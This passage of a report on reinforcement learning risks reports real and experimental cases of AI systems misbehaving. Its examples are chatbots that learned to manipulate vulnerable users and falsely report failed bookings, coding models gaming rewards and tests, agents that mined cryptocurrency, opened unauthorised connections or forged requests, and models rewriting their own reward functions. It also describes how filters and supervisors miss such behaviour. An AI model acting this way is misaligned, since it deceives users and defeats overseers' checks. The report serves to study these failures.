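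*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used another simulation to compare a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that uses RL to maximise engagement over a whole session. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were convenient given what the system showed them, and users with certain preferences were easier to please because they behaved more predictably. The RL recommender moved users towards those preferences. To measure how much this influence harmed users by their own earlier standards, the researchers scored the same recommendations by the preferences users had started with. They also trained an RL recommender whose objective gave equal weight to current engagement, users' initial preferences and the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations.

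| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| RL, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| RL, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 |

A company that tracked only engagement would choose the second system, even though its users would originally have found its recommendations worthless. The baseline is random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

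Developers cannot directly observe real users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past clicks. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the bad one, whose value, measured by users' initial preferences, it put at 1.28 instead of the true −0.08. The researchers deliberately built an environment in which manipulation increases reward, so these results don't show how often it does so on a real platform.

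### Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a list of articles does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users and the researchers trained it further on the ratings.

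In one of the four settings, users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the failure. In the third, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they had strong political opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, left out the risks of harmful choices, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, several times the size of the Llama model, also became much more harmful.

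Not every user would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only a minority who did. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. As a simplified example, suppose these vulnerable users give a rating of 1 for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and everyone else does the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, one that encourages everyone averages 0.02, and one that gives each group the response it prefers averages 1. Training can reinforce targeting even though it raises the average by only 0.02, and a tester who samples conversations at random will find nothing wrong with about 98% of them.

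Standard tests did not detect much of the change. On benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved some benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the model had become safer.

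The experiment supports a narrower claim than the theory makes about changing what people want. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and in most settings the chatbot exploited weaknesses that users already had. The undecided users come closest to the news app example, because the chatbot influenced what they did in order to get better ratings. But Williams and colleagues called that setup unrealistic. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, harm did not increase significantly. They attributed this to unstable training and expected better algorithms to do more harm, which remains a prediction.

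There is now evidence from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions trained on the combined reward, with at least a million prompts for each.

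| | Ordinary | Moderate weight on Love | High weight on Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had received twice the usual number of hearts, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When users typed something unclear, the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both new versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary one.

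This is a mild form of reward hacking on live users. The team noticed it and judged that the moderate weight struck a healthy balance. Reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where manipulation would matter most. But averages over all users, or over all users with the same purpose, would not show whether the chatbot treated one person in fifty differently.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways they would not otherwise endorse. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated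 conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

Users gave low ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and said they regretted it, but above-average ratings when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. Williams and colleagues had only assumed that some people reward harmful answers. These ratings make the assumption more plausible but do not prove it, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

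Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model, the kind of reward model developers use to train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the model to select the best one. The share of risky answers among those selected changed little as the number of options grew. Unlike users, who seemed to like risky answers, the preference model did not favor them, but it offered little protection against them.

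### Three kinds of feedback

In these experiments, the harm usually comes from a cycle in which the system acts, people respond, and their response shapes what the system does next. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of feedback and illustrate them with a thermostat in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley.

*Control feedback* is the system's reaction to what it observes. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the furnace on or off by a fixed rule. *Behavioural feedback* changes the rule. A smart thermostat might notice that the room keeps getting too warm and learn to switch the furnace off earlier. *Exogenous feedback* occurs when the world outside the task changes in response to the system. If many households install smart thermostats, people's idea of a comfortable home may change, and so may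 regional electricity demand. Similarly, video creators may start making angrier videos because a recommendation system promotes them.

A simulator handles control feedback well if its physics is accurate. It can also reproduce behavioural feedback if its simulated users respond as real ones would. Exogenous feedback is much harder to simulate because it involves people and institutions that the designers did not consider part of the task.

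With an ordinary predictive model, the main question is whether its outputs are acceptable, such as whether its loan decisions are fair. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the risks of RL come instead from how designers specify the task, including the reward, what the system can observe and how far ahead it plans. They proposed that developers record these choices in documents called Reward Reports.

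Before training begins, developers choose how far ahead a system will plan, and this choice, called the planning horizon, can lead to bad behavior on the road. A self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead may brake violently just before every stop sign, while one that plans many miles ahead may drive very slowly to save fuel and infuriate other drivers.

The simulated news recommender fits this claim well. Every article it showed was ordinary political news, and a reviewer who checked them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The harm was in the sequence, which resulted from rewarding clicks over 30 steps. But a single output can also be disastrous, such as a command that deletes a company's files. The white paper also acknowledges that the problem isn't unique to RL. A predictive model that developers keep retraining on fresh data can produce the same cycles.

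### Learning safely, and the limits of constraints

A robot that makes ten decisions a second and explores by choosing 1% of them at random takes 360 random actions an hour. In a real office, some of those actions will hit people. A system that has finished learning can stop exploring, but one that trains on real use, as Cursor's coding model does, needs some variety in its behaviour to find improvements.

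*Constrained RL* is a common way to limit the damage. The designers define one or more cost functions alongside the reward and set a limit on each. In the notation of Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, slightly simplified, the problem becomes

maximise over policies π: E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]
subject to: E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ εᵢ for every constraint i

E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and the sums run over all time steps t. The function r gives the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and reaching state sₜ₊₁, cᵢ gives the i-th cost, and εᵢ is the maximum the designers will accept for that cost.

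The advantage of a limit over a penalty is that extra reward cannot make up for breaking the limit. Suppose a careful office robot collects 10 cans a day and bumps into 0.005 people on average, while a hasty one collects 14 cans and bumps into 0.05. If each can earns 1 point and each bump loses 20, then, ignoring discounting, the careful robot scores 9.9 a day and the hasty one 13, so training favours the hasty one. A limit of 0.01 bumps a day rules out the hasty robot, however many cans it collects.

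The form of the limit matters too. A limit of 0.01 bumps a day on average allows one bump every hundred days, but also ten bumps on one day in a thousand. Designers who worry about the second case can limit the probability that the total number of bumps exceeds some threshold, or limit the number of bumps at every step.

All of this depends on the cost function measuring the right thing, and designers write cost functions in much the same way as they write rewards. Suppose the robot detects bumps with a sensor on its front. A policy of driving backwards might collect 16 cans and hit 0.2 people a day, at a recorded cost of zero. It satisfies the constraint and earns more reward than either of the other policies, so it is optimal. It would also be optimal with no constraint and no penalty for bumps, so the only effect of the constraint is to produce a record that shows no collisions.

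Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used a second language model to filter their chatbot's training conversations. The filter removed conversations it classified as harmful so that the chatbot could not learn from them, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and the filter was worse at recognising this as harmful.

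A constraint also has to work during training if the training happens in the real world. For some hazards, no formula identifies the dangerous actions in advance, so the system also has to learn which actions are dangerous. Until it does, it can violate the constraint without warning. For this reason, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe safety and exploration as conflicting aims.

Human intervention is the other main safeguard. A supervisor can replace a dangerous action with a safe one or press an emergency stop. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider such a mechanism mandatory for every real-world RL system, but they do not think it is enough to make a system safe. Their definition of safe RL also requires the right objective. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, a supervisor who needs half a second to react will be five decisions behind. A supervisor also cannot stop a harm that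 is invisible, such as excessive force on a patient's arm or a slow change in what a reader wants.

The supervisor's instructions can also be misspecified. A supervisor told to prevent collisions may let the robot drag laptops off desks. If the robot keeps learning, it also loses the reward it would have earned during each stop, so anything that makes stops rarer increases its reward. It could learn to drive carefully, or to take its shortcuts in corridors where nobody is watching.

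## What has happened in real deployments?

Two well-documented cases of reward hacking in a live product come from Composer, the coding model that Cursor keeps retraining on its users' responses. In both cases Composer learned to avoid bad scores by not doing the work.

### Cursor's coding tools

Cursor first trained on live users with a simpler product called Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained its reward with an example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

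0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. The real reward also depended on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make more elsewhere in the code. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the gain came from leaving out unwanted ones.

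Composer also found ways to get a neutral score, but unlike Tab's score of 0 for silence, these were unintended. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. A discarded example neither encourages nor discourages the model, so it works much like a score of 0. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a one-in-five chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the example, an invalid call then scores −1, so an honest attempt becomes the better choice.

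The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but its reward function set no point at which asking scored worse than editing. Without a change to the reward function, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the function to stop it.

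Despite these hacks, the method seems to have worked. In randomised comparisons of versions of Composer 1.5, lasting edits and user satisfaction rose slightly, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of quality than an independent test would be, but they do come from real work.

### Do users expose reward hacks?

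Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live users, because the model could exploit any step that turns behaviour into reward. They argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

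Cursor's cases only partly support this. The company caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and it did not mention any user complaints. The argument also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", in which case there would be little to hack. The argument works best for hacks that users notice and dislike, provided their dislike lowers the reward.

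Users can also like a hack, as they seemed to when Meta's chatbot learned to collect hearts by saying goodbye. Han and colleagues had good reason to trust hearts as a measure, because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. The team suggested using those scores to block releases that would please users less. A chatbot that says goodbye to collect hearts would pass that check, which is one reason they recommended combining it with separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

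The team found the unnecessary goodbyes by reading conversations, and acknowledged that this method does not scale. The proposed fix was to reward hearts only when a separate model also rated the reply as helpful.

Other hacks are invisible to users. For example, Composer might write a login page that works but lets anyone reset another person's password. The programmer sees a working page and keeps the code, so the edit counts as one that persisted. The programmer sends no dissatisfied message until somebody exploits the flaw, perhaps months later, when the company has already retrained the model hundreds of times. Live users are useful for testing whether an edit does what they asked, but they give little protection against faults they can't see.

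### Agents that misused or damaged their training systems

Cursor traced each of Composer's hacks to a scoring rule that rewarded it. Nobody has identified such a rule for ROME, the programming agent whose training set off a cloud provider's firewall. Its developers, who are affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, found that ROME had used some of the training computers to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Neither action helped with its assigned tasks.

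*Let It Flow* describes these actions as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under RL. An instrumental action serves some further goal, but the team did not identify a reward that mining would have increased. The reward may have been misspecified, but ROME could also have reproduced something from the code and recorded agent behaviour it learned from before RL began, or come across mining while trying out commands. It would help to check whether episodes with mining scored higher than similar ones without it, and whether mining became more common as training went on. Until somebody does, ROME is evidence that an agent in training can act outside its limits, but it isn't a confirmed case of reward hacking.

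The team responded by sorting the unsafe behaviour in its logs into categories and building new tasks with hidden traps. In one, an agent that is supposed to edit code could finish faster by changing protected system files. The team then trained the model further on examples of agents completing such tasks safely. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. Blocking outside connections works whatever caused the behaviour, but training on safe examples is less reliable when the cause is unknown, because the examples may not cover the situations that produce the behaviour.

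DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has described a wider range of incidents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs its agents' sandboxes during training and testing. Some agents looked for the answers to their tasks instead of working them out. They searched the platform's internal files and communication channels for leftover solutions, and tried to forge requests from a user. Others looked online for finished versions of the software they were supposed to write.

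These are failures of the reward. If a program scores an agent by whether its code passes tests, a copied answer earns as much as an original one and takes less effort. Huang and colleagues concluded that checking only the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended.

Answer-seeking can also disrupt the platform's software. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, an agent tried to get around the restriction and corrupted the records that track stored data, which forced the file system to shut down.

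Other damage came from ordinary mistakes that a careless human programmer could also have made. One agent ran a text search over an entire system and triggered a bug that crashed it. Another was practising attacks on a separate test machine but ran the commands on its own system and crashed it. A third started a command that never stops printing, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of output. A penalty for crashes might make these mistakes rarer, but there is no sign that the agents gained any reward from them.

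DeepSeek now limits which files, internal connections and websites each agent can reach, and it removes leftover answers before an agent starts work. Huang and colleagues say these measures address only part of the problem and do not present them as a general defence against destructive behaviour. For example, blocking access to an answer file does not stop the endless output.

### Cooling systems

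Engineers have also used RL to run physical equipment, with some good results. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the system chose the settings of the plant that chills water for the air conditioning. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

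A system with that reward alone would do best by switching the plant off and letting the buildings overheat. The constraints therefore had to contain everything else the operators wanted, and there were 83 of them. The system could guarantee that it met 59, which limited the settings themselves. The other 24 limited future sensor readings, which it could only predict. It used ten neural networks for this and ruled out an action unless

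average prediction + disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

where the disagreement is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. If the water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.5°F on average, the system may take the action when they disagree by 0.3°F but not when they disagree by 1°F. It therefore keeps further from the limit when it is less sure. (The formula is for an upper limit; a lower limit works the other way round.)

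The building's operator had to turn a switch before the system could control anything, and either side could turn it off. Control also returned automatically to Trane's ordinary rule-based program if the system broke a constraint by too much or could not find a permitted action. The system did fail to find a permitted action, because some constraints contradicted each other. Facility managers could easily recognise unacceptable situations, but they had never needed to list them all in advance.

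To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between RL and the rule-based program for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. RL used about 9% less energy than the rule-based program at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the sensor constraints about as often.

Early on, the networks predicted energy use accurately but were no use for choosing settings. The old program had kept many settings constant, so the networks had learned to ignore the settings. The engineers caught this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They then redesigned the networks' inputs and trained only on data from the RL system, which had tried a wider range of settings.

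The system also learned a behaviour in the trials that happened to help. A sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which the constraint used. The system learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would show the permitted 45°F, and this saved energy. If the main sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the same kind of learning would have kept the water too warm without any recorded violation.

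*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these trials as two live experiments rather than a lasting, widespread deployment. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed RL without a public first-hand source showing that RL controls it. However, Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in those data centres, which is some evidence that RL controls the cooling there.

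The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that learned cooling systems have performed worse in deployment when conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions about load or occupancy inflate simulated results. It also describes a system that first imitated an existing controller and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. This system had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on reward shaping, and still saved substantial power.

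### Speed limits on a motorway

The largest of the physical deployments sets speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Since 8 March 2024, RL has chosen the limits on 67 overhead signs every 30 seconds, to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the first six months and about 34 million decisions.

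The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. One penalises high limits in congested traffic, another encourages limits that fall smoothly as drivers approach a queue, and the third encourages high limits when the road is clear. National guidance allows a drop of at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next, so 70, 60, 50 is acceptable but 70, 50, 30 is not. The smoothness term encourages the policy to follow this rule but cannot guarantee that it will, so the engineers removed every choice that would break the rule. For example, if a sign shows 30, the sign before it can show only 30 or 40.

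Further rules correct the policy's choice if it strays too far from the actual speed of traffic, exceeds the legal maximum, or puts a higher limit on one sign than on both its neighbours. The engineers trained the policy in a simulator, then fed it live traffic data for more than two months without letting it change the signs, so that they could see how it would respond to real traffic without affecting drivers. The test was worthwhile because the simulator differed from the road. In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared samples of sensor readings and found that simulated readings differed more from real ones than real readings from different days differed from each other.

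The signs showed the policy's choices unchanged "up to 98% of the time", but that figure excludes signs with a lower maximum limit. With all signs included, it was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the difference is harmless and arose because the policy had trained as if every sign could show 70, so the rules had to lower its choice at signs with lower maximums whenever the road was clear.

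When traffic ahead was moving at less than 30 miles per hour, the RL system had displayed the lowest speed limit 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the previous rule-based program, without giving more false warnings. These figures come from roadside cameras that follow individual vehicles. The RL system's success rate would have been 98% if measured with the radar sensors that supply its data. An evaluation that uses the same sensors as the system can miss the errors those sensors cause.

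The effect on crashes is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the variable limits began in June 2023 with the year after.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When the system showed, or would have shown, a lowered limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in the crash rate, apparently by adding the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. But the rule-based program ran the signs for more than eight of the twelve months after the launch, so these figures cannot show what RL contributed. They call the figures preliminary.

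The system has also changed how people around it work. Some staff at the traffic control centre now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a sign of a crash and check the nearby cameras. The limits typically respond within a minute, whereas the centre's own reports take more than nine minutes. This is a useful example of exogenous feedback, but it also means a fault in the policy could now mislead staff as well as drivers.

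### Matching drivers with riders

Ride-hailing companies have gone further in letting RL learn from live operations. Lyft's system continually estimates the value of having a driver at a particular place and time, and uses these estimates to match drivers with requests. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) reports an experiment that alternated between the old and new methods in all of Lyft's cities. With the new method, requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. The company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

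DiDi, a Chinese competitor, uses a similar method that learns entirely from current trips. Riders might cancel matches that the system rates as good, so DiDi added a separate mechanism to control the cancellation rate. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports gains in drivers' income, completed trips and drivers' response rates in larger cities. DiDi then fully deployed the system in one major city.

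These results show that online learning can work at scale, at least by the companies' own measures. Some drivers, such as those who live far from busy areas, could still earn less even when drivers' average income rises. Mistakes also do less harm here than in most physical systems, since a bad match usually means a longer wait.

### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

It is tempting to count the cases and conclude that RL fails often, or rarely. But the number of published failures depends on much more than how often systems fail:

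published failures = deployments × failure rate × share noticed × share of those published

We can't tell from public reports alone how often deployments fail. Five reports from 1,000 deployments, for example, could mean that 1% failed and half of those failures became public, or that 20% failed and one failure in 40 became public. Nobody knows the number of deployments either.

Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. ROME's mining triggered a firewall, and DeepSeek's agents crashed computers, but a recommender that slowly changed its users' tastes would not trigger any alarm. Cursor noticed Composer's clarifying questions only because it was tracking how often the model edited code.

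Developers usually decide whether their systems' failures become public. OpenAI chose to explain what went wrong with a GPT-4o update, and Anthropic chose to disclose four cybersecurity incidents. A company that publishes nothing may have had no failures or may have kept them quiet, so counting reports by company would make the most open developers look the most dangerous.

A single report can also describe any number of events. Huang and colleagues describe several kinds of misbehaviour but do not give frequencies. One unit of DeepSeek's platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so a behaviour that occurs in one sandbox in a million would occur about three times a day. Their description would fit that behaviour as well as one that occurs in one sandbox in a hundred.

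Published successes are also a biased sample. Companies have much more reason to publish a trial that cut a cooling plant's energy use by 13% than one they abandoned after a week. Even without this bias, a few successes are weak evidence of safety. If each deployment independently has a probability f of causing a serious accident, two deployments will both avoid one with probability (1 − f)², which is still about 5% when f is 78%.

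To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to list deployments before knowing how they turn out, agree on what counts as a failure, and follow every system on the list. The records from Interstate 24 come closest to this for a single system, since they cover every decision over six months. They show exactly how often the safety rules overrode the policy, but that is not a rate of harm, because most of the overrides only corrected a limit that was too high for a particular sign.

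## Does the danger grow as the system becomes more capable?

Researchers can study how capability affects failure in the laboratory by training weaker and stronger agents on the same flawed reward function and measuring how well each one meets the intended objective. Public incident reports can't show whether stronger systems fail more often, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many failures stay private.

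### Stronger agents with the same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river. In each setting, they wrote a "true reward" to represent the intended objective and trained agents on flawed versions of it. They used nine flawed versions in total, of three types.

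In the first type, the reward has the right criteria but the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for sharp acceleration, which wastes fuel. In the second, the reward measures the wrong concept, such as the average speed of traffic when the aim is short journey times. In the third, the reward has the wrong scope. A city that monitors only its highways may reward an agent for pushing congestion onto local streets.

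Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the network grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size.

| Type of flaw | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

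One of the sudden falls involved a self-driving car joining a highway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly, but large networks stopped it on the slip road. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway, and all 21 travel at 25 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops instead, the other 20 can travel at 27, and the average is 20 × 27 / 21, or about 25.7. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, even though the car's passenger never arrives. A developer who tested only the small networks would have seen the car merge normally.

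Other ways of making an agent more capable had similar effects. In the river game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the training reward about the same but reduced the true one. In most of the settings the two rewards were positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the difference between them, so a designer who checked for that correlation would have been falsely reassured.

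However, the count of five failures depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the COVID-19 case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counted as a failure because the true reward also penalized the political damage from acting before the public could see much illness. In the insulin case, the larger network reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. At the study's prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, preventing one visit pays for only about 4,200 extra units. Many doctors would still prefer the larger network's treatment. The other three failures all came from the traffic simulator, so the evidence is narrower than it appears from the count of five out of nine.

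Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On at least one task, each detector picked out the bad policy from a pair of one bad and one acceptable policy less than 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Evidence from language models

A stronger language model may exploit a flawed reward better, but it may also understand the intended task better. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found some evidence of the second effect. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. A hidden set of tests then checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible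 tests might combine two tables and sort rows into groups separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query. Their measure was

reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but they passed fewer of the hidden ones. This gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though even the strongest models had one. The gap also grew with the length of the program. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. On tasks of more than 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points, meaning the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes made the worst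 cases worse.

The gap includes ordinary mistakes as well as exploits. One agent exploited the tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers. An agent that builds every feature without cheating but fails to connect them also has a gap. Weaker models presumably make more mistakes of this kind, so the smaller gaps of stronger models may partly reflect better programming. Companies also give better models longer tasks. If a new model's gap is 10 points smaller on the same task but users assign it programs ten times as long, the worst results could still get worse.

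RL training itself seems to make models exploit loopholes more often. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional RL training. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark's loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, calls this comparison suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from the rates of different models. Those rates also depend on whether a model could inspect the tests, how many times it ran and what the researchers counted as an exploit.

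*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers a possible explanation for sudden changes. To exploit an evaluator deliberately, a model has to be able to predict what the evaluator will accept. In the study's training environment, reward hacking appeared only in models with a measurable ability to do this, and both appeared above a certain model size. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the versions trained to follow instructions were better at this than the originals, but their safety training partly kept them from using the ability. A developer who sees few exploits may therefore have a model that can't find them, or one that can but rarely uses them.

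More training on a flawed reward does not necessarily help either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Even without training for the task, leading models earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on the hidden objective. Training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve performance on the hidden objective, and sometimes made it worse.

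Some reward exploits do much more harm than others, so the danger depends on more than how often they occur. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. According to the review, it is settled that models can do this, but much less certain that they would do so under natural conditions, because the researchers designed the training sequence to elicit it.

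A hack that does no harm itself can also affect the rest of a model's behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o and o3-mini on examples of reward hacking and then tested them for deception. Both models became substantially more deceptive on most of the tests. o3-mini's deception about its use of tools increased during training, whereas this deception decreased in a comparison model trained without the hacks.

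### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain mathematically why better optimisation can make things worse. In their model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some in the reward. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another.

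Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D, and users' limited attention imposes the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose to include only revenue and engagement quality, so the reward is A + B. Suppose the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below 0. An agent that steadily shifts attention towards revenue and engagement then passes through these stages:

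| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers benefit, because revenue and engagement started too low. After the midpoint, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, ending below its starting level. A weak agent that never gets past the midpoint therefore looks like a success.

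C and D end at their minimum once the agent has maximised its reward. If any diversity were left, the agent could increase its reward by trading a little of it for revenue. This holds for every optimisation method.

The harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the example they stop at 0, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

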